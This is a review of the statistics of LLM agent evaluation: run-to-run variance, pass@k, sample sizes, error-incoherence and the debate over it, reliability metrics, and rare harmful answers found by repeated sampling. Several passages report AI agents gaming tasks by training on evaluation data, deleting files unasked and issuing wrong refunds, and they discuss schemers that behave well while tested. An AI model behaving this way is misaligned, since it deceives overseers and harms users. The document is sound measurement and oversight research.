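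| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
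| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

(Each score is the average of ten runs on all 500 tasks, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points.)

The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. At its suggested temperature, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested it once before a change and once after could therefore report a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

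Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any of the six agents, because rounding and the environment can still change a run. The standard deviation was higher at temperature zero for four of them, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it, so this doesn't establish that temperature zero makes scores less stable.

The variation comes only from tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. If it solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent, the variance of its score on N tasks is

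variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

A task adds most to the variation in an agent's score between runs when pᵢ is one half, and nothing when the agent always or never solves it. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted each of 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. An agent can also have a stable score because it nearly always fails. In each of five runs in *SWE-NFI* (2026), one agent passed exactly 4.8% of cases on a check that its changes had not broken the software.

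A stable score can also hide changes in which tasks an agent solves, since gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

### How two runs separate

Two runs of the same agent usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. After that, each run continues from different text, and one may eventually call a different tool or search a different folder.

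Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such case at temperature zero. In two runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Its reasoning was the same in both runs for 93 tokens. Then in one run it wrote that it would "search for the Paginator class", and in the other that it would "check the Django source code". In the first run it searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

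The example shows how a small difference can grow, but not how often that happens. Most early differences may affect only the wording, and runs that diverge early can still both succeed.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines which differences between runs matter. Six models carried out 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the details the models gave those tools, such as dates and search terms. When a model used its tools more consistently, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. Consistency in the details was not clearly linked to success. The scoring accounts for part of the link between consistent tool use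 and success, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool.

In that study, 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, so Yagubyan suggests monitoring agents by comparing their first two tool calls with those of a reference run. But the agents averaged only about three calls even on the hardest tasks, so the first two steps were most of the run. A coding agent that makes 31 calls has many more chances to go wrong later.

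### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Repeated runs make it possible to estimate both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent solved a task in 6 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs. In 6 of these pairs both runs failed, and in 15 both succeeded. So pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 0.87, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 0.33. An agent's score on a benchmark is the average over all the tasks.

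DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its suggested temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on one try. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five tries and 15.5% in all five, so five runs would give mixed results on about 37% of tasks. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve 88% at least once and only 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together because the agent can solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

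Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent. It solved 63.5% of tasks on one try, 76.2% in at least one of five tries and 49.1% in all five. Inconsistency is also large on a newer coding benchmark, *SWE Atlas* (2026), where models often solved only a third to a half as many tasks in all three attempts as they solved at least once.

An overseer who wants to know what an agent can do should look at pass@k, since a persistent user can keep trying, but a company that plans to let the agent work unattended should care more about pass^k.

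### When randomness helps

Retrying helped Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym the most. Its success rate at temperature zero rose by 24.9 percentage points, from 35.4% with one try to about 60% with five. A fully deterministic agent would have repeated the same failures, so the remaining variation was useful here, even though it makes auditing harder.

But pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. *Identical Runs, Different Results* tested a policy that a team could use in practice, which is to make several attempts and keep the one that looks best. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The team could compare the attempts on one set of flights, and the researchers then scored the chosen program on a million others that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program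 scored 0.715, a typical single attempt scored 0.741, and the best of three scored 0.749. The best of ten scored 0.755, so most of the gain over a single attempt came from the first three.

The researchers first rejected any run that had broken the task's rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Only 10 of 312 runs had broken the rules, but these included the seven highest scores. Without that check, retrying would favour rule-breaking. At the rates in the study, at least one run breaks the rules about 9% of the time with three runs and 24% with ten, and when that happens, a team that picks the highest score will often pick a run that broke the rules.

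Randomness can also help within a single run. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero, and the drop in R2E-Gym was larger. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since an agent that varies its steps may avoid getting stuck on a bad approach. The model may also just work badly at a temperature its developers did not intend. The other two models scored about the same at both settings, so a higher temperature does not improve every model.

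The effect could mislead a tester who uses temperature zero for every model. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat the original Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points when both ran at their suggested temperatures. At temperature zero, it scored 19.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 22.3%, which would suggest to the tester that the extra training did harm.

### How many runs it takes to detect two points

Suppose two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in the study. The difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would differ by at least two points in about a third of such comparisons. If one agent were two points better on average, it would still score lower about 17% of the time.

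Averaging over n runs of each agent reduces the standard deviation of the difference to σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of one run. By the usual standard, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 times this amount, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the agents are equal. To detect a real difference Δ in 80% of experiments, Δ has to be another 0.84 times this amount above that threshold. Solving for n gives

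n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

With σ at 1.5 and Δ at 2, n is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs on all 500 tasks, or 9,000 attempts for two agents. Halving Δ quadruples n, so detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, while detecting a ten-point difference takes one run per agent.

Comparing agents on a single task may take many more runs. In the flight-delay study, two agents using the same model differed so little that telling them apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, although three attempts were enough to get a better program.

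### More runs or more tasks

Nine runs can establish which agent does better on those 500 tasks, but the other agent might do better on different tasks. If the tasks are a sample of the work an agent will face, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that no number of repeats can remove. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* separates the two sources. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average score is

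variance = B/n + W/(nT)

Here B is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and W is the variance between runs of the same task. If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, only the first term depends on how the tester divides the runs among tasks. It is therefore best to use as many tasks as possible and repeat tasks only when no new ones are left. If B is five times W, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

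When a benchmark has few tasks, even a large lead may be due to chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared 34 runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks than one that cost $34.16, a lead of 14.6 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test considers only tasks that one run solved and the other didn't. If two agents were equally good, one would solve all of five such tasks about 6% of the time, and all of six about 3% of the time. So a lead of fewer than six tasks, or 12.5 points, can never be significant at the 5% level. The lead usually has to be larger, because each agent solves some tasks that the other doesn't, and because Srinivasan and Menzies corrected for comparing many pairs.

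*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* also proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run, and 0 if all tasks have the same average outcome. The researchers tested models on questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and ran each question 64 times. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with a correlation of 0.63.

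The study's figures imply that W was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's answers to the same question varied more, although the study concludes that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate. GPT-4o had a low correlation because it failed nearly every question, which left little difference between questions. Judging an agent's consistency therefore requires looking at W as well as the correlation.

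### When one run is enough

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the coding study. The researchers tested models on 258 tasks that involve reading images and using simulated phone apps. They repeated the whole test three times for two of the models and concluded that the noise was small, because the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points and the ranking did not change.

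Ma and colleagues found less noise than in most of the coding study's configurations, though still within that study's range of 0.7 to 1.8 points. More importantly, their models' scores were further apart, ranging from 11.6% to 48.8%. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, one run of each model is enough to detect the 7.3-point difference between Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.4. But Opus led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.7 points, or two tasks, and confirming a lead that small would take about 46 runs of each. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the test for either Opus or Gemini, and three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation.

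Newer models show the same pattern. *EvoWeb* (2026) had agents build and update web applications, and repeated the test three times for some models. The standard deviation of the grade across runs was 0.004 for Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The 0.001 difference between Sonnet and Opus is therefore meaningless, but the gaps of 0.05 or more between stronger and weaker groups of models are probably real.

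Small gaps in score are common in research on improving agents. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that rewrite an agent's prompts, stored notes or scaffold and keep the versions that score best. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. Confirming a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, would take about 23 runs per method. That many are needed partly because each run of a method produces a different agent. With one run per method, testers would pick the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

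Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard now requires at least five runs of each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). For agents as variable as the median one in the coding study, five runs each would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

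## Whether models fail the same way each time

Two agents that each fail 20% of the time can need different oversight. A consistent agent might always fail on the same fifth of its tasks. A developer can send these tasks to a person, but retrying won't help, and every copy of the agent will make the same mistakes. An erratic agent might fail on any task one time in five, so retrying or taking a majority vote would correct many of its errors.

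One would also expect consistent errors from an AI system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random, and they disagree about what the results imply about goals.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula from statistics:

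error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a multiple-choice question, each answer is written as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose the options are A to D and A is right, so the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has an average answer of (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). Bias² is the squared distance between this average and the target, which is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Each wrong answer has a squared distance of 2 from the target, so the average error is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. Variance makes up the remaining 0.32, which is 80% of the error.

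| Model's behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses all four options equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks A 80% of the time, otherwise B | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

Pure guessing scores only 0.5 because the average of the guesses is also far from the right answer. To score a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all the questions by the total error. Their main results use a version with logarithms, but they found the same patterns with squared error.

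### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They used graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), coding tasks (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question or runs of each task. For the coding tasks, they compared which of a project's automated tests passed in each run.

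Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer, and on coding tasks where they took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. Errors were clearly more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The models ran at temperature zero, so the variance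 came from their different starting points, not from sampling.

Averaging several answers lowers error-incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged. For the model that is right 80% of the time, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.08, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging 16 answers would lower error-incoherence to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions and confirmed that variance falls this way. They point out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them and try again.

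Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry that an AI could consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained it for. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted.

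### What counts as scatter

Some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than randomness in the model. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers showed each question with ten different sets of sample questions and collected three answers with each set. A model that always answered B after one set and C after another would add to the variance, even though its answers were perfectly predictable from the prompt.

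Error-incoherence also depends on the answer format. In the main experiments, the commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one. A model that gave A 80% and B 20% every time would have no variance, so its error-incoherence would be 0. If it had to pick one option and did so in those proportions, its error-incoherence would be 0.8. Hägele and colleagues tried both formats and found similar trends.

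*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong forum post, questions the comparison of longer and shorter answers to the same question. According to the post, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation between length and variation would still be useful to an overseer, who could treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that another run might end differently, but it would be weak evidence about how the model works.

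### When better accuracy raises the measure

If a model always answers a question with either the right answer or the same wrong one, its error-incoherence on that question is one minus its error rate. So if its accuracy on every question rises from 60% to 80%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, even though it makes half as many mistakes. Not every improvement raises the measure. If a model always failed the same 40 questions out of 100 and now always fails 20 of them, its error-incoherence is 0 both times. The measure rises when a model that was reliably wrong on a question starts getting it right some of the time.

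This could partly explain the result for model size, since accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, where error-incoherence also tended to rise. It can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also improved on the easy questions, where error-incoherence fell. The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain this way. Models were less accurate on the questions where they reasoned longest, which by this arithmetic alone should have lowered their error-incoherence.

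Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They report that most of the usual measures of consistency show the opposite trend. A measure that does not divide by the error can improve while error-incoherence gets worse, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Do scattered errors say anything about goals?

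The forum user RobertM made the best-known criticism, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagines a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. He also argues that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability. The small models that imitated the step-by-step procedure ended in the wrong place because they could not follow it, not because they had a different goal. A model that always picks B because it has misunderstood some chemistry is another example.

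Two of the paper's authors replied in the comments on the post. One agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", though its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still has the old term. The other author defended the inference, arguing that if a model's deviations from its training are mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues is less likely to be the same across copies or over time, which would make it less dangerous. This author also expects measured trends to predict the failures of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

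They also disagreed about schemers, models that hide an unwanted goal and behave well while they think someone is testing them. The author argued that a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM answered that a schemer would look incoherent but friendly during the measurements. He seems right on this point. If a schemer does what its testers want in every test, they can measure only its ordinary mistakes, and they can't learn anything about its hidden goal from how those mistakes split between bias and variance.

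Another commenter objected that optimal behaviour is often random. In matching pennies, for example, a rat with the best possible policy wins half its games at random, so its error-incoherence is 0.5 if winning is the target. A rat that always went left would lose every game to the strongest computer opponent and have an error-incoherence of 0.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also on LessWrong, suggests a way to test directly why an agent fails. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and take the harmful action anyway. To tell these apart, a tester could repeat the instruction just before the decision, or offer the agent a way to ask for more information. Failures that continued after both changes would be better evidence of bad values. The post predicts that most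 of the measured incoherence comes from agents losing track of instructions, but nobody has run the test.

Reports of real incidents leave the same uncertainty. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that a coding agent that deletes files without being asked may be pursuing a different goal, or may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. Rerunning the agent would show whether it deletes the files every time, but even if it did, that wouldn't show it has a different goal, because a misunderstanding can also recur on every run.

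Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a clear right answer, which leaves out most open-ended goals. They also believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. If a training target differed from what the developer wanted, they would expect that difference to cause most of the error as models improved, because the other errors would shrink. The results are decent evidence that long tasks produce inconsistent mistakes, but weak evidence about whether a future model would have a stable goal of its own.

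### Mistakes that come back

Other researchers have found that many errors repeat, even between runs that sample at random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models on following paths through images and reporting a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence from 42% of the time for Kimi-K3 to 74% for GLM-4.6V. Independent guesses would rarely match, because there are so many possible sequences.

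A small model that reads text from images was even more consistent in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026). When it misread the same piece of text twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% in a simulation with independent errors.

Models also repeat errors on science questions. According to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA cases for every person who ran the test. An overseer who treated agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy would have trusted these wrong answers. Some of the errors may come from the order of the answer options, since shuffling them lowered accuracy, and a few questions may have a wrong answer key.

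In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that loan officers ask about applicants' bank statements. They wrote two sets of documents for each question and answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got one version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the other wrong as when it got the first one right. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

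The ratios alone do not show that models fail the same way each time. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and flips a coin on the rest. After an error, the chance of another error on the same question is one half. After a correct answer it is only one sixth, because most correct answers come from the easy questions. The ratio is 3, although chance caused every error. Better evidence comes from Toles and colleagues, who read Gemini's reasoning for 36 of its wrong answers. Some of that reasoning, for example, included the assumption that all wire transfers are international.

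These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can have many fixed misconceptions even if variance makes up a growing share of its error as its reasoning gets longer.

### Models that contradict themselves

Varying answers may also come from an unclear question or from a model that has no preference. Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both explanations by writing 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked every model each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted each set of 20 answers into groups, so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups. The entropy of these groups is zero if all the answers are compatible.

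Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only about 0.09 bits. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so it does not prove these models are coherent in general.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow bad examples to study misalignment were much less consistent on the test, with average entropy 0.14 to 1.2 bits higher. When asked who it was, a model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible kinds of answer. Another, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" Researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with a stable bad goal, but these results suggest that some of them have no stable goal. Adding ordinary data to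 the training of two politically slanted models restored their consistency, though the researchers ran only a few such trials.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, approach the subject as safety engineers do. Aviation and nuclear regulators want to know whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, fails in foreseeable ways and limits the damage. The researchers turned these concerns into twelve measures:

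| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
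| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, 0.64 if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have different consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04.

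It also shows why researchers can disagree about whether models are becoming more consistent. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90% on every task. Its outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.64 because its results vary less. But if each run counts as a pass or a fail, its error-incoherence also rises, from 0.8 to 0.9, because variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

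Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could and kept the default settings for reasoning models. They warn that agents may be less consistent at higher temperatures, which some agents need for their best accuracy.

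Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both tests. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Stated confidence became a much better match for success rates, and most models handled failing tools well, but many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded.

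Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. For outcomes, the pattern may partly arise because a weak model can be consistent by always failing. If an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50% on every task, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. We should therefore expect consistency to lag somewhat behind accuracy while agents are learning to do tasks they used to fail.

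Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent solves half the time should score 0 for consistency, but the five runs will often split four to one or five to zero by chance, and the average score is 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure, even though a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. No current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, they say, and developers can put safeguards around a fixed set of failures more easily than around failures that change from run to run. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

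### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

where the most severe violations count as 1. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99. Suppose it scores 0.7 in each of the other three groups. Averaging all four would give it about 0.773, compared with 0.775 for an otherwise identical agent that never does any harm. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard requirement instead, so that a good score elsewhere can't make up for a decline.

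On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to find and grade the violations, so some counts may be wrong. With only 130 runs per model, the test could easily miss a violation that happens once in a thousand runs.

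## Asking a model the same harmful question ten thousand times

Many safety tests ask a language model each harmful question once and record whether it refuses. A model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will almost certainly refuse in such a test, but a user who keeps asking will probably get help eventually. The elicitation probability of a question is the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour, such as helping with a crime. A single refusal shows only that this probability is below 100%.

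### The chance of seeing a rare answer

If the elicitation probability is p, n independent answers all miss the behaviour with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as with runs of an agent, so

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Elicitation probability | 1 answer | 100 answers | 500 answers | 10,000 answers | 30,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
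| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 39% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 3% |

If a model shows a behaviour once in 10,000 answers on average, 37% of sets of 10,000 answers will contain no cases of it, while some will contain two or three. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour needs about 30,000 answers.

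### What a record without failures proves

Testers usually have the opposite problem. They have seen no failures in n attempts and want to know how high p could still be. With 95% confidence, p is at most about 3/n, the same bound as for runs of an agent. The 3 comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for groups of more than 30 patients. For five patients, it gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

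Ten thousand refusals in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million answers without a failure. The 95% confidence applies to each question separately. If a test asked 313 questions n times each, and each question had a true failure rate of exactly 3/n, about 16 of them would still produce no failures.

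A model can give one harmful answer and still pass the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a hypothesis test, in which the tester sets a threshold rate and checks whether there are too few failures for the true rate to be that high. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 answers if none is harmful, or about 4,700 if one is. The tester has to fix the number of answers in advance or use a procedure designed for checking results along the way. Otherwise, they could keep adding answers after each failure until the result looks acceptable, which gives the model extra chances to pass.

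All these figures assume independent answers. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that answers from a working service may be correlated, for example because of temporary conditions on the server, and that the usual margins of error may be too narrow as a result. The assumption is especially doubtful at temperature zero, where a hundred answers may be nearly identical. A hundred identical refusals do not show that the rate is below 3%.

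### Five models and 313 requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testers miss when they collect only one answer to each request. They put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark, to five small open-weight models, without any trick to get around the models' safeguards. They first collected one answer to each request at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

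| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An overseer who saw only the greedy answers would have found 5 requests that Llama-3.1-8B helps with and missed more than 200 others. The two columns differ in both temperature and number of answers, but the number matters a great deal, because the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the researchers drew more answers at temperature 1.

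The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B in the last column is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request counts the same whether one of its answers was harmful or half of them were. The harmful answers also vary in how much they would help a criminal. One that scored 0.75 warned that forging a passport is illegal and then offered general steps "for educational purposes".

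### Why the safer model can change

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had been answered about 1,000 times, and to more requests after that. The order can change because models differ in how their risk is spread across requests. Suppose two models each face 100 requests. Model X gives a harmful answer 10% of the time to 10 of them and never to the others. Model Y gives one 0.1% of the time to 60 of them and never to the others.

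| Answers per question | Questions on which X fails at least once | Questions on which Y fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 60 |

(These are averages over many tests.)

X looks worse than Y with up to about 180 answers per question. Beyond that, Y looks worse, because X has only ten risky questions, while more answers keep revealing new failures in Y. Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different patterns of use. If every user asks one question once, X produces about 17 times as many harmful answers as Y. But a persistent user who can ask each question thousands of times will get help with six times as many questions from Y as from X. Developers of coding agents face the same choice between the average success rate and pass@k, except that a success here is a harmful answer, which the overseer wants to prevent.

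### Refusals that flip

Asking a question a few times is enough to find out whether a model often answers it inconsistently. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 answers. Among the five answers at a given temperature, labels differed on an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

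Some of these changes are between refusing and giving a heavily qualified answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with a change fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as full help, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

Some label changes also come from the judge. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text all five times on 154 requests, but the judge labeled those identical answers differently on nine of them. Most of the model's other greedy answers varied in wording, probably because of rounding. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical from run to run, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused changed.

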